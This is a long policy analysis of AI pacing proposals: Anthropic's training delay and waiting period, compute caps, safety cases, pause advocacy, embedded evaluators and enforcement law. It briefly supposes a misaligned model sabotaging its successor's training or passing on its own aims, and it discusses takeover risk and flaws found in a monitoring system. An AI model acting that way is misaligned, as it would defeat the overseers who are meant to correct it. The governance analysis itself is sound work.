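The AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison between companies that made promises in Seoul and companies that did not. The seven Seoul signatories in the Index average 1.4 on a scale where a C is 2, while the two non-signatories, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, average 0.7. But the Index gives companies credit for signing, and the comparison group has only two companies. Two of the signatories, xAI and Mistral, also scored below Alibaba Cloud.

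A better test would follow both groups over time. Suppose, using invented figures, that the share of signatories doing red-teaming rose from 40% to 70% after they signed, while the share among other companies rose from 20% to 45%. The signatories' share rose by 30 percentage points and the others' by 25, so the promise would account for at most about five points if the two groups would otherwise have improved equally. King and Lenox could make this kind of comparison because the law required every large chemical factory to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined Responsible Care, but no such record exists for AI companies before July 2023.

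## Whether the proposed slowdown is large enough

A company can keep its commitments and still slow down too little. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, he hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI models reach critical capabilities, but he did not say how much Anthropic itself would slow down. On 30 November he gave several figures. Within two days, safety-focused critics had estimated that the measures would add anywhere from a few days to a few months.

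### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and that the company would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough by then. Small-scale research continues during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on clusters with tightly restricted access.

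After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on the capabilities of future models. Staff may use the new model for safety and security work during those two weeks, once the company has judged it safe for internal use. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and a "first small step".

Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has put all new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, while Tech Trenches describes a hold on the general release of some newer models. Either way, Anthropic can still use an unreleased model to develop the next one, as it could with Mythos earlier in the year.

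Amodei also wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if a qualified agency extended the period. The law would also require testing and embedded evaluators, and let officials block a model that reached a certain capability without matching safety measures.

He calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the gaps between American developers are so small. That is a fair way to judge how much the company gives up. But the time everyone else gains depends on when any company first builds a dangerous model, and one developer can fall behind without changing that date much.

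Anthropic was also progressing quickly before the new measures. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that it is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to AI itself. If the measures slowed this progress by a tenth, Anthropic would still be advancing about 1.8 times as fast as in 2025.

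### How a waiting period slows self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement works as a loop:

1. A developer finishes training a model.
2. Its researchers use the model to write code, run experiments and suggest better training methods.
3. They use those methods to train another model, which helps them more than the last one did.

If each model speeds up research enough, each new model takes less time to develop than the one before. Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

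Research does not stop during the wait, because people carry on with the previous model. The time lost therefore depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose it would let researchers work *g* times as fast as the old one. In a waiting period of *D* days they do only *D*/*g* days' worth of the work they could have done with the new model, so they lose

*D* × (1 − 1/*g*) days.

The table applies this formula to one generation of models, assuming that the research for a generation takes longer than the waiting period.

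| Research speed with the new model | Days lost with a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.3 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 times | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 5 times | 11.2 | 48 | 72 |

A waiting period slows progress only a little while new models are slightly better at research, but slows it a lot when self-improvement is fast and most dangerous. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, argues that people who doubt self-improvement will be rapid should find such a rule easier to accept, since on their view it would change little.

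The two-week wait also gives researchers some chance to notice that a model is misaligned before it helps train its successor, a benefit the table leaves out. A misaligned model might sabotage that training or try to give the new model its own aims.

### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has built a mathematical model of how AI might automate its own development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the model to estimate how much Anthropic's measures and the proposed law would delay two milestones: AI that can do all AI research at the level of the best humans, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The last column compares each delay with the one to two years that Amodei hoped for in September.

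| Measure | What it delays | Median delay | Share of one to two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | 2–4% |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 4–8% |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | 8–17% |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | 15–42% |
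| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Under 1% |

Lifland stresses that the figures for the legal waiting period are highly uncertain and represent the middle of a wide range of outcomes. He also generously assumes that the legal period begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. The estimates for the 14-day wait are based on it staying in force throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. If OpenAI or Google did not adopt the wait and reached a milestone first, Anthropic's wait would not have delayed that milestone.

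The comparison with Amodei's goal is also rough, because the "critical levels of capability" he wrote about may come before or after Lifland's milestones. But on these estimates, even the law Amodei wants would gain less than half of the shorter period he hoped for, and Anthropic's own waiting period would gain less than a tenth of it.

Häggström reached a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. After reading the new essay, he raised the speed in his analogy of a car in fog from 50 km/h to 85. He supposes that after six more generations of Claude, self-improvement will reach the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would give humanity 84 extra days of life, or less than three months.

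By the same multiplication, a 60 to 90 day law would gain 360 to 540 days, roughly what Amodei asked for. Lifland's estimates are much lower, as one would expect if researchers keep working with older models while they wait. In the formula above, six generations that each doubled research speed would gain 42 days instead of 84. Häggström knows that his figure is too high, since he explicitly assumes that no progress happens during the waits. He chose this assumption to favour Anthropic, and he argues that even then the gain is tiny compared with the danger.

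He also objects that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but will adopt only 14 unilaterally. He argues that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Anthropic could reply that if it waited longer, it would lose the lead that makes its example influential. But if safety requires at least 60 days, the choice of 14 reflects how long Anthropic thinks it can wait without losing that lead.

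### Why postponing one training run changes little

A six-week delay gains only two or three days because a model's abilities depend on both the computing power used to train it and the quality of the training methods and data, which researchers are constantly improving.

If Anthropic's researchers improve their methods at a steady rate, a training run that starts six weeks late can use six more weeks of improvements. The model arrives later but is better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November, and the company may still be able to start training the next model on schedule. The main loss is the help the new model would have given researchers in the meantime. Lifland thinks his estimate of two or three days slightly understates the true delay.

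Postponing training can even add risk if research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the improvements that accumulate during the delay a "software overhang". If developers held back their training runs for a year, the next runs could bring a sudden jump in capability, and spies could steal the unused methods in the meantime. He concludes that pacing works much better when it also slows research.

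The six weeks may still be valuable. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment, and a better-protected model is safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. Moving more than 100 people out of other teams could also slow research, and the estimate for the postponed run does not include that effect.

### Capping the computing power used for research

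A cap on computing power would restrict research that continues when a training run is postponed. Developers need computers to test new methods, generate training data and run the AI agents that increasingly do this work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and limit the share they use to improve capabilities. The hypothetical company in their example uses 64% for that and 19% to serve customers. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of self-improvement by about a year.

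The companies could keep all their computers running by using the freed ones to serve customers or do safety research. A capped developer would therefore keep earning money, and might earn more in the short run.

For the company in the example, the cap would reduce research computing to less than a quarter of its former level. Progress would fall by a smaller proportion because, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains, each further step in capability takes several times more computing than the last. A percentage cap also allows more computing as a company grows. If the company's total computing power tripled every year, the 15% share would provide as much computing as the original 64% after about 16 months.

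Setting the cap at a fixed amount avoids this problem. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests allowing either no computing for AI research or 10% of what companies were spending at the end of 2026. He would also accept a six-month waiting period or a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research.

A compute cap slows all research from the first day, while a waiting period matters more as the models improve. For this reason, the LessWrong users elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would combine them if politics allowed. They rate a cap alone as equal to or slightly better than a waiting period alone.

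Amodei's worry that companies could evade limits on inputs is partly justified here. Larsen and Dean admit that much safety research also makes models more capable, and that nobody has precisely defined the difference between safety and capabilities research. The AI Futures Project's August proposal addresses this by requiring companies to publish their safety research results. A company that secretly improved capabilities while claiming to do safety research would have to share the improvement with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. However, some safety teams would then avoid working on their company's most advanced methods for fear of revealing them.

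### Making progress depend on proof of safety

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If companies needed safety cases to continue development, outside auditors would review them, and a company that failed to convince the auditors would have to stop until it answered their concerns. The checkpoints Amodei proposed in September are a version of this idea.

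In August the AI Futures Project thought a well-run system of approval by auditors would be the best form of regulation. A compute cap would delay development mostly while models are still fairly weak, whereas auditors could delay it later, when models are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. Unlike a cap, auditors' approval would also reward a company for choosing a safer but more expensive design, or for withdrawing a model that it caught misbehaving.

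Such a system can still be lax, depending on how much risk it permits. In the group's numerical example, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and safety cases reduce that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Under that limit, three developers could each run a risk of about 1% a month for about 17 months before their combined risk reached 40%. The group calls this limit enormously high and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours.

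Westover, writing for the same group on the day Amodei's second essay was published, argued against relying on safety cases now. He said nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to use their own judgement while companies pressed them to approve. Development might then continue much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". He compared the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. He also warned that a thief could steal the methods for building a dangerous model before its developer had finished it, a risk that auditors would miss if they looked only at finished models.

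A company that slows down now gives competitors and foreign governments some evidence that it is serious, but if it only promises to stop once things become dangerous, they have to trust it.

The group had already warned in August that companies would pressure the assessors and that a badly run system could crowd out rules that are harder to manipulate. Its two posts therefore differ mainly on whether to wait until the science of risk assessment is ready. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra before outside testers could say whether it was safe supports Westover's position. A compute cap has the opposite fault, since it would slow a developer with a demonstrably safe model as much as a reckless developer. This objection is weak while nobody can demonstrate that a model is safe, but it would become stronger as the science improved.

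On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed common limits on capability, based partly on perplexity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Developers would not cross these limits until they could monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough. Altman endorsed the idea. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start, so nobody can calculate how long it would delay development. Four days earlier, Leicht (2026) had complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that people argue for and against pacing when "no one knows what that means".

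### The case for a full stop

None of these rules would satisfy the critics who want AI development to stop first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence anyway, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

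He wants an international agreement because a country acting alone can slow down only until its rivals catch up. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and that an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Its plan for such an agreement, Plan A, would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", as Thomas Larsen put it in Axios' *First look* (2026), instead of a single year.

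The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, wants to delay superintelligence "for as long as necessary", according to its statement of its views, and sets no date for resuming. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a report by its governance team, justifies this by arguing that humanity could probably survive many disasters that people might cause with AI, such as the rise of a police state, but could not recover from an AI that permanently took power away from it. MIRI's draft treaty would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of research, which makes it stricter than a compute cap, which slows the approach to superintelligence but doesn't rule out reaching it.

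PauseAI also wants a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful models until developers know how to build them safely and the public has democratic control over them. Because of the second condition, a technical solution to alignment would not be enough to end the halt.

Some critics think companies should stop even without an agreement. Häggström supports this position, which Scott Alexander named SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in order to criticise it. Alexander also favours a global pause but doubts that one will happen. If it doesn't, he wants companies and employees who take alignment seriously to be among those building the technology, and their departure would undermine that plan. Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need an extremely good reason to continue.

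Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, but he doubts that the same careful engineering will work for superintelligence. He concludes in *Being Against Handoverism* that the only acceptable plan is not to build superintelligent AI, because every alternative he knows of would either hand control to the machines or fail in some worse way. He discusses a hopeful proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, in which trustworthy AI models stay ahead of untrustworthy ones and keep them in check. Even this proposal requires a limit on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know how to set one.

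### Replies to the critics

Amodei answers that a pause is neither possible nor a good idea. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) gives the fullest argument that it is impossible. The United States, China, Russia and other powers would not trust one another enough to stop, and they would not let rivals inspect their most advanced technology. Each would gain by cheating. Detecting cheating would require monitoring computing all over the world, and even if the others caught a large country, they could not force it to comply.

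This argument is strong against a treaty, but most of it applies equally to Amodei's hope of slowing AI through an agreement with China. A pause might be simpler to police than a slower pace. The AI Futures Project notes that a government could order its companies to use all their computers for serving customers, so that auditors would not have to separate permitted from forbidden research. It concedes that countries that distrust each other might have to start by switching off most of the chips.

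Amodei fears lost benefits and authoritarian states, and Leicht adds that a country that halted might have to resume later from a weaker position. The loss of benefits would be smaller than it sounds if businesses have barely begun to use the models they already have. Semafor's *View* argues, in discussing Plan A, that current models could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today. New medicines may be an exception, if finding them requires more capable models. Semafor's *View* also says that the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale", because it relies on world leaders setting aside self-interest.

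Amodei's belief that the risk depends on developers' choices is also a reply to these critics. In his second essay, he lists choices such as how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, Lifland's table measures the wrong thing, because a few weeks of good safety work could matter more than a year of merely waiting. But choosing carefully also takes time. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, gives that as the basic reason for restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026).

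A small measure can also grow. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, those companies soon take more interest in the practice. The 14-day wait could spread the same way, and then a law could extend it to 60 days and an agency could extend it further. Lifland thinks 14 days is far too short, but he calls the commitment "non-negligible" and sees value in practising. Companies would learn which models the rule should cover and what work to exempt before much depended on the answers.

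AI companies have a mixed record of copying each other's safety commitments. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators within a day, which supports Amodei's view. But several companies weakened their pledges to pause around the same time as Anthropic did, and Google announced no delay. Companies are probably less likely to copy a waiting period than an evaluator programme, because any competitor that declines to wait gains an immediate advantage.

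### How long alignment will take

Amodei's critics mostly accept that small delays are better than none, but they call the measures inadequate because they expect alignment to take much longer than the extra year or two he hopes to gain. Lifland thinks it will take "many years" to make the risk very small, even if AI speeds up the safety research. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that a series of pauses and small advances might have to last "decades or more".

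A simple calculation with invented rates shows the effect of this disagreement. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% without any slowdown. Each extra year of safety work halves the risk in the middle column, while halving it takes ten years in the right-hand column.

| Extra time | Risk left if it halves every year | Risk left if it halves every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15% |
| 4 weeks | 14.2% | 14.9% |
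| 4 months | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| 1 year | 7.5% | 14.0% |
| 2 years | 3.8% | 13.1% |
| 10 years | Under 0.1% | 7.5% |

If alignment progresses quickly, Amodei's proposed law would remove about a fifth of the risk, and a two-year slowdown would remove three quarters. If it progresses slowly, even a two-year slowdown would leave most of the risk, and only a slowdown of a decade or more would make a large difference. No single country could slow down for that long without losing its lead, so people who expect slow progress on alignment consider a treaty very important.

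A short delay can still be worthwhile if progress is slow. At the slower rate, a one-year delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is more than the 0.64 points needed to justify it at this level of risk in the earlier calculation of lives lost while waiting. So someone can agree with Lifland about how hard alignment is and still support Amodei's law as a start, as Lifland does.

Evidence from 2026 does not settle which column is closer to the truth. OpenAI's quick repairs in September concerned the containment of today's agents, and nobody has a superintelligent model to study. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, a rule that lets development continue while that question is open. MIRI wants everyone to stop until somebody knows how to build AI safely.

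## Whether anyone can check and enforce the promises

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period doesn't slow anything if its researchers quietly start using a new model on the third day. Holding the company to its promise would require verification, meaning a way for outsiders to find out about the breach, and enforcement, meaning a consequence for the company such as a fine, a court order or a loss of customers.

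Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer would gain $100 million by breaking its promise to wait and that outsiders notice one breach in ten. If the only penalty is a $1 million fine, the expected cost of cheating is $100,000. Evaluators inside the company who notice nine breaches in ten would raise that to $900,000, which is still far too little to deter the developer. The fine would have to exceed $111 million even with those evaluators. But if exposure cost the company $200 million in lost business, the evaluators would be enough without any fine. Verification alone can therefore work, but it does little unless customers, investors or staff punish a broken promise.

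### How the embedded evaluators work

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had the employee-like access that Amodei had promised in September. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The six do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it can share details when the need is great enough. METR's other researchers cannot see the embedded team's work.

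Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction hides. Other evaluators have weaker rights. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
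|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | None named | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | METR | Similar to an employee's | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |

Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic became more flexible during them. The terms METR obtained are fairly strong, but Anthropic decides which evaluators get them.

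### What METR has found

METR was reviewing Anthropic's safety work before any METR staff had desks at the company. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In May METR reviewed the section on the dangers of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. That section relied heavily on evidence outsiders could not see, including an internal survey about the use of models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* disclosed that METR had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Reviews of two sections of the August risk report followed on 20 October and 5 November.

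METR also produced the estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR acknowledged Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. The redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. Readers know that something important is missing, but they cannot check METR's reasoning. Any attempt to verify pacing will run into this problem, because competitors would also like to have the facts that show how fast a developer is moving, such as how it uses its computing power.

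After reading the findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its scaling policy. If she is right, verification worked, but Anthropic interprets its own policy, and METR cannot make it accept her reading or act on it.

The embedded team is also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some unreviewed. The March exercise suggests that even one person can find real flaws. Krell's objection is stronger when a report finds no flaws, because the team might not have had time to look in the right place.

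### The comparison with bank supervisors

The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors because they are in banks only at the government's insistence. He argues that this kind of monitoring doesn't work without government force and the threat of severe fines.

A bank cannot refuse to be examined by regulators, who can fine it, remove its executives or restrict its business if they find serious faults. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its management. The restriction lasted more than seven years. Many safety advocates want AI developers to be subject to a similar limit on growth, which a company could not lift by itself. METR could report that Anthropic's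 safeguards had failed, but it could not order Anthropic to stop training.

Government power does not guarantee that anyone notices the problem. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had examiners inside Wells Fargo while the false accounts were being opened. Its own 2017 review found that they knew of 700 whistleblower complaints in 2010 and did not follow them up properly. Bank examiners must also keep most of their findings confidential, whereas METR can publish. Karpf is right that METR lacks a regulator's power, but he goes too far in saying that monitoring without it doesn't work. The nuclear industry's inspectors had no legal power over a badly run plant but could still embarrass it, although at Peach Bottom that was not enough until the government closed the plant.

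### How independent the evaluators are

Critics who want less regulation and critics who want more both doubt that METR is independent. HotAir's conservative commentary *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that Amodei's rules would rely on institutions controlled by Anthropic, its investors, its founders' relatives and friends, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. Karpf, who wants the government to supervise AI companies, quotes the blogger SE Gyges as saying that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". An evaluator can lose its independence if the company it evaluates pays it, shares its outlook or can dismiss it, and METR's position is different on each of these.

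METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses significant amounts of free computing on their models. METR's *Featured Research* adds that it takes no compensation for risk assessments. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. That rule does not mention investors, and some of METR's donors have had a financial interest in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and he is the main source of money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR donations. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded another donor, Schmidt Sciences, also invested in that round. Anthropic's listing made any shares they kept far more valuable. These links make HotAir's suspicion about investors more reasonable than METR's refusal of company money alone would suggest, but they do not show that either man has tried to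 influence METR's reviews.

Karpf also argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what Anthropic's employees do will eventually apply for a job there, and that someone hoping for a job has a reason to be lenient. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has written that METR must compete directly with AI developers for staff. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should help it compete. But it has no shares to offer its staff, so the temptation Karpf describes remains.

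**Shared outlook.** METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for which the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation at the time, later joined Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei (Dario's sister). People in such a small field may share assumptions without anyone giving orders. Accelerationists would expect those assumptions to make METR exaggerate the danger, while safety-focused critics might expect it to go easy on a company it regards as responsible. On the speed of research, at least, METR does not seem to have just confirmed what it already believed. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

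The most serious of the three threats is Anthropic's power to dismiss its evaluator. Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement, and no law would prevent it. METR could embarrass Anthropic by announcing that it had lost access, but evaluators who want to stay may soften their criticism to avoid being dismissed.

Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. Andersen had two conflicts of interest at once. Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, and Enron could replace it. METR refuses payment, which removes the first conflict, but the companies it evaluates can still replace it.

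The best evidence for separating evaluators from the companies they check comes from an experiment in India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. At randomly chosen plants, the researchers assigned the auditor instead of letting the plant choose, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish polluters. Still, an AI law could copy this arrangement by having an agency assign evaluators and pay them from a pooled fund.

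Anthropic's other commercial evaluator has a more obvious conflict of interest. NDTV reports that in September Anthropic said it was working on an arrangement for Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models and assess whether they behave as intended. Accenture and Anthropic had announced a joint business group in December 2025, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture earns money by helping customers adopt the product that Faculty would test. Faculty may still do good work, but METR's refusal of payment isn't evidence that Faculty is independent.

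### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Much of the industry promised outside evaluation on 29 September, when President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names the executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk, and Huang of Nvidia. Nadella attended the meeting but didn't sign for Microsoft, although he had backed independent auditors two weeks earlier.

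The Accord is one page long and contains four main duties. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes each one.

| Each company's duty | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|
| Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack other systems unintentionally | How much monitoring is enough |
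| Empower an internal team to check that the controls work and problems get fixed | Whether the team can stop a training run or a release |
| Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator | Who chooses it, what it can see and whether it can publish |
| Have an independent committee of the board oversee the controls and receive the reports | What happens if the chief executive disagrees with the committee |

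The third duty goes beyond the 2023 White House promises, which included outside tests of models but no outside check on whether a company's own controls worked. However, the auditor only has to assess whether those controls are "operating as intended", so a company could comply by adopting weak controls and having an auditor confirm that they work as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method.

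The board committee's power depends on how secure its members' seats are. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who resist him. A committee would be harder to remove at a company without a controlling shareholder.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. None of the Accord's duties limits how fast the companies train new models.

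### Whether voluntary promises delay binding law

Safety-focused critics also object that a voluntary promise can take the place of a law. Legislators have limited time, and an agreement signed at the White House makes the problem look less urgent. If the companies later withdraw their promises, there is no law to protect the public.

In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, OpenAI asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Developers could then have satisfied a state law by signing a voluntary agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also changed his position on binding rules. In 2023 he told the Senate that he would create an agency with the power to grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval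 before release would be disastrous.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day review, but the administration shelved it after Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against it, according to *Free to Build* (2026). Three months later both men signed the Accord.

These cases show that companies sometimes use voluntary arrangements to avoid stricter ones. It's harder to show that Congress would have regulated AI if companies hadn't made voluntary commitments. Congress has failed to pass a general privacy law after more than two decades of debate, so the commitments aren't needed to explain its failure to regulate AI.

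Anthropic, at least, is asking for more than the Accord. In his second essay, Amodei argues that the public would be endangered if even one company backed out of its voluntary promises, and he proposes legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and the government could block a model's release or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. The other three principles cover embedded evaluators, the waiting period and the checkpoints already described.

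Anthropic (2026) says it has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, though the group cannot spend the money on elections for public office. By contrast, Andreessen's firm and Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that raised more than $100 million in 2025 and opposes many state AI laws. Brockman's signature on the Accord is therefore weak evidence that he wants its duties to become law.

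### Laws that make promises enforceable

California has turned some of the companies' promises into legal duties. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. They must also report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. A company that ignored its own framework used to face only criticism, but the state's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million for each violation.

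A developer with revenue of $65 billion a year takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. By the arithmetic above, a fine that small deters a profitable breach only if exposure hurts the company in other ways. Under SB 53, developers still write their own frameworks, and may weaken them if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

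Vague wording makes enforcement harder still, because even when a law requires a company to follow its framework, somebody has to decide what the framework means. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as high, and the group said OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the wording had been ambiguous.

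New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach, requiring developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and setting penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The European Union has stronger powers. In August 2026 its AI Office became the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over frontier AI, according to Founders Pledge. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which would be nearly $2 billion for the company with $65 billion in revenue, and can have a model withdrawn from the European market.

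Existing federal law can also make a voluntary promise enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business practices, and it has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. In 2012 Facebook settled such a case by accepting an order not to mislead its users. The commission later accused it of violating the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. The same approach could work if an AI company advertised a waiting period and secretly ignored it. It would work less well for a promise to "aim for" safety, or for one the company had openly withdrawn. For a first offence, the commission can often obtain only an order, with fines to follow if the company breaks it.

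Karpf cites Khan, the former FTC chair, as saying that the agency could be much more aggressive towards AI companies. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry that included Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The agency can demand internal documents, so the inquiry is a form of verification that companies cannot refuse. However, an inquiry does not establish that anyone broke the law, and the FTC's power to act against deception does not let it set a safe pace for AI development.

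### The fight over preemption

A federal law could preempt these state laws, replacing them with a national rule. Developers reasonably object to following 50 different sets of rules, but a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws can leave companies with fewer duties than before.

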